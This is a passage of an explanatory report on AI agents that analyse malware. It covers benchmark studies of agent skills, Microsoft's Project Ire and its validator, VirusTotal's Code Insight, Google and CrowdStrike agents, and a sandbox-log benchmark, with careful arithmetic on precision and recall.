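Li and colleagues examined a small number of these runs in detail. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they checked, the second agent never opened the skill. In Claude Code, both stages shared one run, and writing the skill sometimes left the agent unable to finish the task. When agents used their skills, they tended to trust the contents. One skill for measuring vital signs by radar included a script whose limits were too loose to catch its own implausible results. The skill selected by people included a cross-check that the agent's version lacked.

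These explanations don't fully account for the drop. An agent that never opens a skill should do about as well as one without a skill, yet Codex and Gemini CLI each fell by more than 11 points. Some failures also came from the experiment's design, such as using one run for both jobs. The results are still a reason not to let an agent write a malware-analysis skill without review. A mistaken rule in the skill would affect every file the agent used it to examine.

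### Hacking contests and the value of feedback

In *When Skills Don't Help*, Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about skills. They reanalysed an earlier experiment with 15 challenges from capture-the-flag contests, in which competitors break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find hidden text called a flag. The challenges included reverse engineering but not malware. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted each challenge three times with each of four sets of written procedures, making 180 runs. MCP servers gave it the same tools in every run, including the Ghidra decompiler.

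| Written material | Length in tokens | Challenges solved | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool descriptions only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) | 20.1 minutes |
| Lessons from earlier sessions | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) | 19.1 minutes |
| Step-by-step templates | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) | 18.5 minutes |
| Lessons, templates and guides to using them | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) | 17.1 minutes |

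Agents given the fullest set of procedures solved only four more runs than agents given the tool descriptions alone, a difference of 8.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6. The procedures could therefore do slight harm or help more than the average skill in SkillsBench. Chacko and colleagues say they have not shown that the effect is zero, so their title is stronger than their evidence.

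The documents also differed from real skills. They were written before the skill format existed, and the agent received all the text at the start instead of opening the relevant parts when it needed them, which makes the procedures seem to require more reading than they would as skills. Chacko and colleagues argue that a possible gain of 8.9 points isn't worth 61 times as much procedural text, but this ratio excludes everything else the model reads during a 20-minute run.

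They think the gain was small because the agent could learn what it needed from its tools. Under this explanation, which they call the feedback-bandwidth hypothesis, skills add less when an agent gets consistent, precise and fast feedback. In a hacking contest, a debugger returns structured data about the program's memory, and an attempted break-in either produces the flag or fails within seconds. An agent that tries the wrong approach soon finds out, so it has less need for instructions warning against it.

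The hypothesis makes three predictions that researchers could test:

- Replacing structured tool output with raw text should make skills more useful.
- Skills should help less on tasks with frequent, immediate checks than on tasks with rare or delayed ones.
- Instructions that contradict the feedback should do harm, while instructions that provide something the tools can't, such as a profession's conventions, should help.

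Chacko and colleagues have not tested any of these. They support the hypothesis by comparing their result with an earlier version of SkillsBench. In that version, skills added 51.9 points in healthcare and 41.9 in manufacturing, where they think agents get poor feedback. The current version no longer has those categories, and its largest gain is 28.8 points, in natural science, so the contrast is smaller than when they proposed the hypothesis.

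They also offer a rival explanation for why the procedures didn't seem to help, a ceiling effect. The agent already solved 77.8% of runs without procedures, which left little room for improvement. Their numbers make this quite plausible. The fullest set of procedures reduced failures from 10 to 6, a 40% reduction. In SkillsBench, skills eliminated 25.5% of failures on average and 38.7% in the best combination. By this measure, the procedures helped at least as much as the SkillsBench skills, although a difference of four runs could easily be due to chance.

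The security tasks in SkillsBench fit the feedback hypothesis somewhat better. An agent can usually test a repair, a fuzzer or a detection rule, and skills produced no average gain on the five tasks of this kind. The average pass rate on these tasks was about 41% without skills, which left plenty of room to improve. The two large gains came from tasks that require findings about data, where a wrong answer may look no different from a right one. But a simpler possible explanation is that the skills for those two tasks contained better information, or that the models knew less about the tasks to begin with.

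### What the hypothesis implies for malware verdicts

If Chacko and colleagues' hypothesis is correct, skills should improve malware verdicts more than they improve unpacking scripts, because an agent can test a script but gets very weak feedback on a verdict. This is an inference, as their paper does not discuss malware verdicts.

Written procedures seem likely to help with mistakes that a short rule would prevent. GPT 5.1-mini called the Equation Editor document clean because it had no macros, and a skill could list the other ways a document can attack a computer. Procedures seem much less likely to help when the agent has to weigh several ambiguous signs, because experts may not be able to write down how they do this. G DATA's analyst gave the agent a skill for writing reports, which also can't be checked quickly, and the reports still contained errors. There was no comparison without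 the skill, so it may have helped, but not enough to prevent those errors.

Weak feedback also makes a bad skill more dangerous. One of the hacking challenges required the agent to infer a secret from how long a program took to respond. The agent solved it in two of three attempts with the templates alone, but in only one of three with the fullest set, because the added lessons led it to a technique that doesn't suit such problems. Three attempts are too few to prove much. Still, an agent in a contest at least learns that it has failed, while one that follows a bad rule about malware could finish its report and move on to the next file without learning of its mistake. Skills may therefore affect verdicts more than they affect scripts, for better or worse.

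A strict procedure can also discard information that a model would otherwise have used. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) compared two ways of judging programs from the same evidence. A language model either gave its verdict directly or listed claims about the program's behaviour, which fixed rules then turned into a verdict. The direct verdicts were more accurate by 3.7 to 20.9 points, depending on the model. The study tested one particular set of rules outside the model, not a skill, so it doesn't show that written advice would have the same effect. But it suggests that a skill should help a model weigh evidence rather than reduce its verdict to a points system.

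### The closest direct test

The most relevant comparison comes from incident response, the work of investigating an attack and repairing the damage. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set up ten cloud servers and attacked them. They gave agents a read-only copy of each server's disk and the alerts from a security product, then asked them to find out what had happened and write a plan for fixing it. Between 60% and 70% of the attackers' actions had triggered no alert, so an agent that only followed the alerts would miss most of what the attackers did.

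Without skills, agents often did that. They also tended to suggest only the most obvious repair, such as removing a malicious file without replacing the passwords the attacker had stolen. The researchers then wrote skills based on a professional response team's routines. These covered how to investigate a server and organise repairs, and included report templates, but contained no answers for the ten servers.

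Some of the gains were large. On one server, GPT-5.4's score for its repair plan rose from 26% to 83%. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 68% to 88% for finding persistence mechanisms and from 49% to 75% for planning their removal. However, GLM-5.1 became worse at detecting problems on two servers, by 12 and 11 points. The researchers think it probably stopped searching once it had covered the categories in the skill.

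The larger gains in planning fit the feedback hypothesis, since an agent can't test a repair on a read-only disk. But agents had scored lowest on planning, so they had the most room to improve. The templates may also have raised scores by reminding agents to include items on the checklist that three language models used to grade the reports. Such reminders are useful to a response team, whose plan needs to address details like stolen passwords, but less useful for deciding whether an unfamiliar program is malicious.

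In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), four models initially judged every malicious case benign. With a set workflow, three gave the right verdict more than 90% of the time and the fourth 81%. But the workflow also let the models request more information, which may explain much of the improvement, so it is hard to tell how much the procedure itself helped.

There appears to be no published test that compares agents with and without a malware-analysis skill. A survey by Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution*, lists two main benchmarks for the usefulness of skills: SkillsBench and one that tests whether agents can reuse sequences of tool calls. Neither involves judging malware.

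Researchers have tested agents that follow a fixed procedure for malware, but without a comparison group. In *TRIAGE-CPG*, Sava, Küchler and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same instructions for sorting Windows programs into benign, suspicious and malicious. The instructions told the models to consider harmless explanations, much as Zeltser's server does. Some models still sent many harmless programs for further analysis but caught more malware, while others cleared most harmless programs but missed more malware. Models following the same written procedure can evidently differ considerably in how cautious they are, so a team can't assume that a skill tested with one model will produce similar verdicts with another.

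A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give several models the same malicious and harmless files with a skill, with no skill, and with an unrelated text of the same length. The unrelated text would control for length, since Li and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain in SkillsBench may come from giving the model more text. Scoring harmless files separately would show whether a skill makes an agent better at telling malicious files from harmless ones or just more likely to call any file malicious.

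## Microsoft's Project Ire: an agent that classifies files unaided

Project Ire is an AI agent that reverse engineers a program of unknown origin and decides whether it is malicious, without an analyst's help. Microsoft announced it as a prototype in August 2025. The company's Defender security software scans more than a billion devices a month and regularly finds files that experts have to review by hand. Microsoft intends Ire to take over some of that review.

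G DATA's analyst found that agents were worst at giving verdicts, and Zeltser's server relies on an analyst to check the findings. Ire works without an analyst, so the system itself has to check what the agent finds. Microsoft tested it on both harmless and malicious files, so we can estimate how likely an alarm from such an agent is to be correct.

### From triage to verdict

Ire receives only the file it has to classify. Microsoft's *Project Ire*, the project's home page, specifies that the agent has no metadata, earlier labels or telemetry (data that security software collects from customers' computers). The agent therefore can't copy other scanners' verdicts, as the models in G DATA's laboratory did, but it also lacks evidence that an analyst would want. For example, it can't find out whether a support team or an intruder installed a remote-control program.

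The analysis begins with triage. Automated tools identify the file's type and structure and pick out areas that may deserve attention.

Next, the system reconstructs the program's control flow graph, a map of the orders in which its instructions can run. Each point on the map is a block of instructions that always run one after another, and each line leads to a block that can run next. An "if" statement, for example, produces two lines. Ire builds the graph with Ghidra and angr, a framework for analysing compiled programs. Microsoft describes the graph as the backbone of the system's memory. Radey and colleagues pointed out that cutting a long program into pieces hides the connections between them. The graph probably helps with this problem because it records those connections outside the text the model is reading. Axios' *Microsoft unveils AI agent that can autonomously detect malware* (2025)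 describes the division into stages as a way to avoid overloading the agent.

The language model uses the graph to work through the program function by function, calling tools to identify the important functions and writing a summary of each. The tools include several decompilers, a search of technical documentation and sandboxes that analyse a computer's memory, so Ire can use dynamic as well as static analysis. However, the two sample reports in Microsoft's announcement discuss only code.

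One of these reports, on a program for disabling antivirus software, shows why the connections between functions matter. One function contains a list of process names that belong to security products. It calls another function, which ends any running process whose name contains given text. Either function alone would be weak evidence of malware, since an installer might look for antivirus software that could interfere with it, and any task manager can end a process. But a program that passes the names of security products to a function that ends processes is clearly meant to shut those products down.

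Each result goes into what Microsoft calls a chain of evidence, a log of how the system reached its conclusion. A reviewer can trace a claim in the final report back to a function in the program. When a verdict is wrong, developers can look for the step that caused the error.

The reviewer needs to go back to the code itself. The functions in the sample reports have descriptive names, such as TerminateProcessesByNameSubstring, followed by what looks like the function's address. The system probably invented these names, and Asjad's experiment showed that such names can look convincing without good evidence behind them.

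### The validator

Before giving its verdict, Ire can call a validator that compares the claims in its report with the chain of evidence. The validator also draws on statements by the malware reverse engineers on the project team. *LCC-LLM* (2026) proposes a system with similar checks for tracing malware to its source. The paper lists unsupported indicators and invented threats among the common faults of language models in this work, and the system uses a verification step and a quality check to catch them.

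Microsoft's published example comes from the same antivirus-disabling program. One function tests a stored value and, if the test fails, triggers an interrupt, a signal that stops normal execution. Ire labelled this as anti-debugging, a defence against analysts examining the program as it runs. The validator flagged the claim as unsupported. The final report still lists anti-debugging as a possibility, with a note that the system could not fully validate it against the expert statements.

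The function is probably harmless, because ordinary Windows programs use one of its two interrupts to shut themselves down when they detect corrupted memory. Microsoft later fixed the problem by updating the decompiler's rules, which suggests that the error began in a tool's output and the model then relied on it.

The verdict did not depend on this claim, because the code that ends antivirus programs was enough to classify the file as malicious. In this example, the validator therefore made the report more accurate but did not prevent a wrong verdict.

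A validator of this kind can test only the claims that the agent makes. If the agent never examines the function that steals passwords, the validator will have no claim about stolen passwords to check. It should therefore prevent more false alarms than missed detections. It might even cause some missed detections by discouraging the agent from reporting suspicions that are correct but hard to prove. Microsoft has not published results without the validator, so its effect on either kind of error is unknown.

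The other sample report concerns a rootkit, malware that hides deep in the operating system. Ire found a function that sends web requests and wrote that malware could use this ability to receive commands or steal data. It also found functions that communicate with drivers but did not specify their purpose. Microsoft describes the case less cautiously than the agent did, listing "web-based command and control" among the features that Ire identified.

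### Two tests in 2025

Microsoft first tested Ire on Windows drivers, programs that usually connect the operating system to hardware and often run with extensive privileges. The malicious drivers came from Living off the Land Drivers, a public database of drivers that attackers use to bypass security controls, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. Ire classified 90% of the drivers correctly.

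The second test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft calls "hard targets", and the results were much worse:

| | Windows drivers | Hard files |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 4% |

Ire missed about one in six of the malicious drivers and about three in four of the hard files that were malicious. Its false positive rate was twice as high on the hard files as on the drivers, but still fairly low.

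The main reason is how the hard files were selected. Microsoft says they were files that none of its automated tools could classify and that were waiting for expert reverse engineers, although Axios describes them as files that Defender had flagged. Malware that matched a known sample or that a conventional classifier could recognise had already been removed from the queue, as had most obviously harmless software. Ire's recall of 26% therefore applies only to malicious files that Microsoft's other tools had failed to identify, so each one it caught was an additional detection.

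The hard files also all dated from after the language models' training cutoff, so the training data could not have included information about them. The malicious drivers came from a public database, and the training data may have included some of their names or descriptions. Microsoft does not report checking for this.

The driver test may also have been too easy because, like Andam and colleagues' test, it took its malicious and benign files from different sources. But the database lists drivers because of how attackers use them, and attackers sometimes exploit flaws in drivers that honest companies wrote. Those drivers are labelled malicious more because of their history than their code, which may have made some of them harder for Ire to recognise.

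A study of other language models suggests one reason an agent might miss so much malware. *Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"* (2025) compared seven models' accounts of malicious programs with 62 reports by human experts. The models often noticed suspicious code but failed to find the decisive evidence or to connect scattered pieces into a complete attack. These two failures accounted for more than 58% of their errors. The models worked without Ire's tools or its control flow graph, so the percentage doesn't apply to Ire. But an agent that had the same weakness and needed evidence for every claim would tend to classify a file as benign when it couldn't assemble enough evidence against it.

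Some of the errors attributed to Project Ire may also be mistakes by the people who labeled the files. Microsoft does not explain how it determined which hard files were malicious, although the experts who were due to review them probably decided. The company notes that there is no easy way to compare how different reviewers classify threats. It also published no scores for human analysts or other AI systems on the same files.

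### What an alarm is worth

Microsoft did not publish how many of the hard files were malicious, but its three figures imply an answer. Let *m* be the malicious share. Ire flagged 26% of the malicious files and 4% of the benign ones, and 89% of the files it flagged were malicious:

0.26*m* / (0.26*m* + 0.04(1 − *m*)) = 0.89

Solving this gives *m* ≈ 0.55, so about 55% of the files were malicious. The calculation assumes that Ire labelled every file either malicious or benign. Because Microsoft rounded its figures, the true share could be between about 50% and 60%. The driver figures imply a similar share, about 54%.

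If there were 4,000 hard files, roughly 2,220 were malicious and 1,780 benign. Ire would have caught about 580 of the malicious files, missed about 1,640 and wrongly flagged about 70 benign ones.

Ire's benign verdicts gave reviewers of this queue almost no information, although its malicious verdicts were quite informative. Ire classified about 3,350 files as benign, but about 49% of them were malicious, compared with 55% of the whole queue, so experts would still have had to examine every one. If Microsoft had acted on the malicious verdicts without further review, the queue would have shrunk by about 650 files, or a sixth, but Defender would have blocked about 70 harmless programs.

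The precision of 89% also owes a lot to the large share of malware in the queue. Suppose that Ire's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, but only 1% of the 4,000 files were malicious. The counts below are rounded to the nearest ten:

| | About 55% malicious | 1% malicious |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious files caught | 580 | 10 |
| Malicious files missed | 1,640 | 30 |
| Benign files flagged | 70 | 160 |
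| Benign files passed | 1,710 | 3,800 |
| Precision | 89% | about 6% |

Only about one alarm in 16 would then be correct. Because Microsoft's figures are rounded, the precision would be somewhere between about 5% and 7%.

The drop occurs because, on the hard files, Ire flagged malicious files at only 6.5 times the rate of benign ones (26% divided by 4%). If the two kinds are about equally common, that ratio is high enough for most alarms to be correct. If there are 99 benign files for every malicious one, only about 6% of alarms will be correct. Andam and colleagues' classifier had almost the same ratio, so its result was also about 6%.

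Ire did much better on the drivers, where the ratio was about 42. Even so, its precision would fall from 98% to about 30% if only 1% of the drivers were malicious. In such a collection, an agent that caught 26% of the malware could flag only about one in 3,000 benign files and keep a precision of 89%, whereas Ire flagged one in 25 benign files in the hard set.

The 6% figure is an illustration, not a forecast of how Ire would perform on ordinary files. Most ordinary programs are easier to judge than the ones in Microsoft's queue, so Ire would probably catch more of the malware and raise fewer false alarms. Microsoft also has little reason to run a slow, expensive agent on every file when cheaper tools can handle most of them. If the company uses Ire only on a queue like the one it tested, the 89% figure is more relevant.

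But that number depends on the mix of files in the queue. If Microsoft's other tools improved and caught more malware before it reached the experts, less of the queue would be malware, and Ire's precision would fall even if the agent were as good as before. A company that ran a similar agent on every program its employees download would face a very different mix of files and couldn't expect nine in ten alarms to be right.

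### The LOTUSLITE file

Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* (2026) describes a more recent success with a single file. LOTUSLITE is a backdoor, a program that gives intruders continuing access to a computer. IT Brief New Zealand's *LOTUSLITE backdoor targets US policy bodies with lures* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Acronis described it in January 2026, after attackers had used it against organisations connected to the US government.

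Microsoft's staff searched VirusTotal for files that behaved like the malware in Acronis's report and found one whose hash Acronis had not listed. On 28 May 2026, only one of VirusTotal's 72 scanners flagged it. A week later, 7 of 70 did, including Microsoft's, but scanners from several large security companies still did not. Those companies' full products also monitor running programs, so they might have protected customers by stopping the malware when it started.

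The staff gave Ire the file without background information. Ire classified it as malicious in a single run, using only its decompiler-based tools. Its report described how the program installs itself, starts again after the user logs in and hides its code. It also covered the format of the messages the program exchanges with its operators and the numbers that represent their commands.

One function writes a registry entry that starts the malware at login, but its name refers to unregistering a network filter driver, which suggests software that intercepts traffic deep inside Windows. Ire noted the name as suspicious but did not claim that the program intercepts traffic. If it had, defenders might have written detection rules for something the malware may never do. The LOTUSLITE file also contains the name of a hacking group in plain text, which Microsoft notes could bias a model's verdict.

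Microsoft checked Ire's report against Acronis's analysis of an earlier specimen. Both programs let an operator run commands, browse folders and upload files in pieces, and both disguise their traffic as communication with Google and Microsoft services. The file names, folders and other surface details differ. Ire's report never mentioned LOTUSLITE, so Microsoft's staff matched the file to that family, although the article's title credits Ire.

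The variant was also better known than Microsoft's comparison suggests. Acronis (2026) reported an updated version on 21 April, five weeks before Microsoft picked up its sample. Hackread's *Mustang Panda Hits India and S. Korea with Updated LOTUSLITE Backdoor* explains that the developers had changed the marker that identifies the malware's messages. The new marker matches the one in Microsoft's file. By mid-May, *MustangPanda New Backdoor LotusLite*, by the independent analyst 0x3obad, had described another file with that marker. Microsoft's table compares its sample only with the older version, which it resembles less than the updated one.

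Ire received neither report, so none of this detracts from how it read the code. But the case is weaker evidence that finding such variants requires an agent, because someone who had read the April report could have searched for files with the new marker and might have found this one.

The case shows that an agent can work out, without help, how real malware operates when most scanners don't recognise it. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the report includes details that a model can't easily guess, such as a message format and a set of command numbers. The verdict is much weaker evidence than the report. Microsoft's staff chose the file because they already had good reason to think it was malware, and an agent that called every file malicious would have given the same verdict.

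A single success also can't show how often Ire succeeds. Microsoft does not report how many other files it tried, or whether a second run on this file would have produced an equally good account. In one 2025 test, Ire missed three-quarters of the hardest malware but still caught about 580 files, any of which might have made a good example for an article. Microsoft did publish Ire's full report, so other analysts can compare it with the file.

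### Use in Defender

In August 2025, Microsoft said it would use the prototype inside its Defender organisation under the name Binary Analyzer. A year later, the company still wrote on its project page that Ire "will ship" as Binary Analyzer. It does not appear to have confirmed a release since.

Microsoft has used some of Ire's work, however. It calls a detection strong enough to justify blocking a file automatically a "conviction case". At the launch, it announced that Ire was the first at the company, human or machine, to write one for a particular sample from an advanced persistent threat, a skilled and usually well-funded group that targets chosen victims over a long period. Defender now blocks that sample. The project page refers to several such cases but doesn't give the exact number, or the number of Ire's attempts that Microsoft's experts rejected.

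The page also repeats the precision and recall from the driver test but omits the results on the hard files, which are closer to the work Microsoft wants Ire to do. There appear to be no newer overall figures for either kind of file. Language models have improved considerably since the 2025 tests, so Ire may well catch more than a quarter of the malware among hard files now. The LOTUSLITE report is consistent with that, but only another test on a large set of unclassified files, including harmless ones, could measure the improvement.

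## VirusTotal's Code Insight: one AI reading of every new file

Microsoft built Project Ire for files that its tools that need fewer resources can't classify. Google's VirusTotal service aims in the long term to have AI examine every file it receives, more than two million a day. Its Code Insight feature uses Google's Gemini models for this. It gives a model a prepared summary of a file and asks once for an assessment, whereas an agent would investigate the file step by step.

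### From a program to a single model call

Code Insight began in early 2023 with scripts of under 25 kilobytes. As Gemini became able to take in more text, VirusTotal added Office documents, PDFs and software packages. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes the extension to Mach-O files, the compiled programs that run on Apple's Macs and iPhones. Once decompiled, such a program can be too long for even the largest models to read at once, and sending all of it would be too slow and expensive.

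VirusTotal therefore shortens each program before passing it to the model. Its software extracts the points where the program can start running, the main functions it shares with other software, relevant text strings and summaries of selected functions. It decompiles the code with Binary Ninja. The result fits within Gemini's million-token limit, so the model can write its report in a single call, whatever the program's size. Quintero and colleagues describe this as a fast first-pass triage that doesn't try to reconstruct the program's full logic.

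The main disadvantage is that the software has to choose what to include before the model has read anything. An agent that finds a suspicious web address can retrieve the function that uses it, but Code Insight's model can only use what it was given. In Microsoft's antivirus-disabling example, a summary that left out either of the two key functions would have made the program look much less dangerous.

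The model also can't test its guesses. It could not have emulated the code that assembled the web address in G DATA's Equation Editor document. It could only have worked out the address by reading that code, if the summary included it.

The number of files makes this compromise hard to avoid. Two million files a day is about 23 per second. In July 2024, Google Cloud ran 1,000 Windows programs from VirusTotal's incoming files through an earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which took 12.72 seconds per file on average, excluding unpacking and decompiling. At that speed, VirusTotal would need to run about 300 model calls at once. If every file got an eight-minute agent session, like Zeltser's AutoIt analysis, it would need to run about 11,000 agents at once.

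The cost would also be prohibitive. Even at 5 euros per file, the low end of the range that G DATA's analyst gave, using agents to analyze two million files a day would cost 10 million euros daily. Google presumably pays much less to run its own models, and many files are simpler than G DATA's samples, but agents would still cost far more than quick readings. For most files, the realistic alternative to a quick AI reading is that nobody reads the code. Quintero and colleagues estimate that even large operations reverse engineer fewer than 1% of new files by hand.

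### One day of Apple programs

On 18 October 2025, VirusTotal received 9,981 Mach-O programs for the first time and ran all of them through Code Insight. The model received no metadata or antivirus results. Code Insight flagged 164 of the programs, while 67 were flagged by at least one antivirus engine.

Quintero and colleagues then looked at cases where the two disagreed. Thirty of the 67 files were false alarms by Microsoft's engine, and Microsoft corrected its signatures on 31 October. ClamAV, an open-source engine, had flagged three more under a label for cracked software. This was correct under ClamAV's policy, but Code Insight found nothing inherently malicious in them, and the reviewers agreed.

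One company's mistakes therefore made up 45% of the files that any engine had flagged, which is a good reason not to treat a single antivirus detection as proof. The result is weaker evidence of Code Insight's skill, because a system that called every file benign would also have cleared all 33 files. The 30 files may not be independent successes either, since one faulty signature can match many similar programs. Reviewers also found Code Insight's explanations of these files accurate, which is better evidence of its skill.

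Code Insight also found malware that every engine had missed. Quintero and colleagues mention several confirmed cases and describe two in detail. One was a Mac program that downloads a script from an attacker's server, runs it and sends data from the computer back to the server. Code Insight described these steps and gave the server's address, and manual reverse engineering confirmed every detail. Three engines flagged the program nine days later, and 11 did by the next day.

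The other was an add-on for jailbroken iPhones, whose owners have removed Apple's restrictions. It offered the paid features of Adobe Lightroom, a photo editor, for free, but also showed a fake login prompt and sent the stolen passwords to the attacker through Telegram. No engine had flagged it by 3 November, more than two weeks after it arrived.

Code Insight's report on the add-on was less complete. The published summary mentions a custom display on top of the app, hidden text and a link to a Telegram channel, and describes these as consistent with piracy, credential theft or phishing. Quintero and colleagues say Code Insight found the fake login prompt, but the summary they quote doesn't mention it. The human expert's account describes the prompt and explains how the passwords reach the attacker.

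The difference may come from how well the evidence was hidden in each program. The add-on was heavily obfuscated, while the Mac program's server address was apparently easy to extract. If so, a single reading works best when the important evidence is easy to see, and a heavily obfuscated program is more likely to need an agent or an analyst who can decode it.

### An accurate description and a wrong verdict

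Code Insight also flagged the harmless MCP server of Hopper, a commercial decompiler. It correctly reported that the server kept a connection open to another program, exchanged structured messages and handled commands, but concluded that the server was malicious.

The mistake is understandable because a backdoor also waits for commands, carries them out and returns the results. As with remote-control programs, the code may not show who sends the commands or whether the user agreed to the installation. Project Ire's validator might not have prevented this error, because the claims about the component's behaviour were true.

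More context would probably have helped. Code Insight had only the file. An agent with access to outside information could have checked who signed it, looked up the product it came with and read the documentation. Because MCP is now so common, a system that judges programs in isolation is likely to encounter many more harmless programs that resemble backdoors.

### Why the test gives neither precision nor recall

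The published counts cover only part of a comparison between Code Insight and the antivirus engines:

| | At least one engine flagged it | No engine flagged it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code Insight flagged it | At most 34 | "Nearly 100" | 164 |
| Code Insight did not flag it | At least 33 | Not published | 9,817 |
| Total | 67 | 9,914 | 9,981 |

The figures in the first row are inconsistent. Quintero and colleagues imply that Code Insight cleared the 33 files that Microsoft's engine and ClamAV had flagged. Code Insight and an engine could then have both flagged at most 34 files, so Code Insight must have flagged at least 130 on its own. But Quintero and colleagues report "nearly 100" and don't explain the difference.

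Even a complete table would show only how often Code Insight and the engines agreed. To calculate Code Insight's precision, we would need to know how many of the 164 flagged files were really malicious, and Quintero and colleagues did not publish a verdict for each file. They write that the vast majority of the findings were "technically sound", but Code Insight gave the wrong verdict on the Hopper component even though its description was technically sound.

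The answer would also depend on what counts as malicious. Many of the files that only Code Insight flagged were adware, game cheats or key generators, which create licence keys for software the user hasn't paid for. Some security teams would block all of these, while others would count some of them as false alarms, so two teams could calculate considerably different precision from the same verdicts. As with Project Ire, precision would also depend on how common malware was among the files.

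Recall is even harder to establish because it requires knowing how many of the 9,981 files were malicious. Code Insight and the engines together flagged at most 231 files, so at least 9,750 passed both. Quintero and colleagues don't report checking any of these by hand, so any malicious files among them would be missing from the results. The false positive rate is unknown for similar reasons.

Reviewers could estimate how much malware Code Insight missed by checking a random sample of the unflagged files, but the sample would need to be large. If they checked 300 and found no malware, they could be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the unflagged files were malicious. But 1% of the 9,750 unflagged files is still almost 100, which could easily be more than Code Insight caught.

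Comparing Code Insight with more scanners wouldn't solve the problem either. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 agent skills from a public library. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal's antivirus engines mainly search for malware in the bundled files, while another scanner assesses the risks in a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests. A flag from a single scanner can therefore be a real finding or a false alarm, and only an independent examination of the file can determine which.

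### Agents that keep a workspace

Google's paid service, Google Threat Intelligence, also includes an agent that can investigate a file further. According to Google Threat Intelligence's *Agentic Platform*, an analyst uploads a file in a chat, the service runs it in a private sandbox, and the agent writes a report from the results, which include Code Insight's explanation.

Until May 2026, the agent handled each prompt separately. Google then gave it an isolated workspace that lasts for the whole session, where it can browse folders, read configuration files, extract code and carry evidence from one step to the next, according to Google Threat Intelligence's *Advanced HTA & Office Document Analysis + Persistent File System in Agentic* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic, Self-Service API Key Rotation, domain_exact* (2026) reports that Google added emulation for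 certain malicious scripts in June. These tools let the agent do much of what Code Insight's single call can't, such as following a lead or running code to see what it produces.

The deeper analysis takes longer. Google's documentation says reverse engineering an Android app takes 5 to 10 minutes, and only if the app is smaller than 5 megabytes and not heavily obfuscated. That is reasonable for a file an analyst has chosen to examine, but not for two million files a day. According to the documentation, users can see each tool call, partly so that they can spot invented findings, and Google advises them to double-check critical information.

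Some of the agent's features address problems that appeared in other laboratories. *Automated Malware Triage and Analysis with Google Agentic Threat Intelligence* (Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) reports that the agent extracts and decompiles the script inside a compiled AutoIt program. Zeltser's AutoIt walkthrough doesn't mention this step. Google's May update also gave the agent a fixed procedure for Office documents that covers Equation Editor attacks, the kind that GPT 5.1-mini missed.

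Google has not published error rates for the agent, and Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra's four case studies can't replace them. All four files were malicious. In three cases, the agent could draw on what Google or others already knew about the file or the attack. The fourth file was new to Google's database, but the private scan had flagged it as malicious before the analyst asked the agent for a report. None of the cases shows whether the agent can reach a correct verdict without such help.

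Access to other scanners' results could also make the agent less useful as a second opinion. The agent's documentation lists antivirus detections among the evidence it uses for verdicts. Code Insight had not seen the results from Microsoft's engine when it contradicted them on 30 files. An agent that had seen them might have accepted the false alarms, as the models in G DATA's laboratory tended to do.

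The security company CrowdStrike sells a similar product called the Malware Analysis Agent. Software on a customer's computers can automatically upload suspicious files to it. The agent examines each file's structure and code, runs it in a sandbox, checks it against more than 5,000 YARA rules and searches a collection of over 8.5 billion samples for similar ones. It then writes a report with a threat level, the likely malware family and recommended fixes.

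CrowdStrike's agent can also act on its findings, for example by isolating affected computers or blocking an attacker's servers. A false alarm could therefore cut off a computer that someone needs for work. CrowdStrike writes that its agents leave defenders in control of every decision, but also that this one runs without human intervention. The agent logs every step, so an analyst can find a mistake afterwards, but CrowdStrike doesn't specify which actions an analyst must approve first.

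CrowdStrike gives no error rates for the agent. It instead cites a 2025 evaluation by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, in which CrowdStrike says it achieved 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives. It says "the same core technologies" that power the agent played a central role in this result.

But MITRE (2025) evaluated whole security products and did not test the agent separately. It used two simulated attacks, modelled on the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese espionage group Mustang Panda. The attacks included stolen identities and intrusions into cloud systems, which a product can detect without analysing any files. A product could therefore score 100% even if its malware agent often gave wrong verdicts. The score also doesn't distinguish CrowdStrike much from its competitors, since several of the 11 participants claimed 100% detection, according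 to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations*.

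## Controlled tests of malware judgement and reverse engineering

To measure how well AI analyses malware, researchers can give several models the same material and compare their answers with known ones. This is more direct than evaluating a whole security product, but such tests are still rare. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a review of research on security agents, includes only two papers on malware analysis and detection and calls it the least developed area. Much of the evidence therefore comes from reverse engineering tests that don't involve malware.

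### Reading a sandbox log

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can interpret sandbox logs. The researchers, from Meta and CrowdStrike, ran malware in CrowdStrike's sandbox and logged each program's processes, files and network connections. The samples included ransomware, password stealers, remote-control programs and malware that evades or disables security software. A language model, Llama 3.2 90B, wrote multiple-choice questions about each log, with up to ten possible answers. A validator model discarded invalid questions, and security experts checked the rest, editing where necessary. This produced 609 questions.

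The models, which all predated GPT-5 and Claude 4, answered between 23% and 34% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would score about 0.63%, because a model got credit only if it chose every correct answer and no others. A model that chose three of a question's four correct answers got no credit for it, so 34% isn't as bad as it sounds. Deason and colleagues published these corrected figures after a security team at Microsoft found a bug in the test's code.

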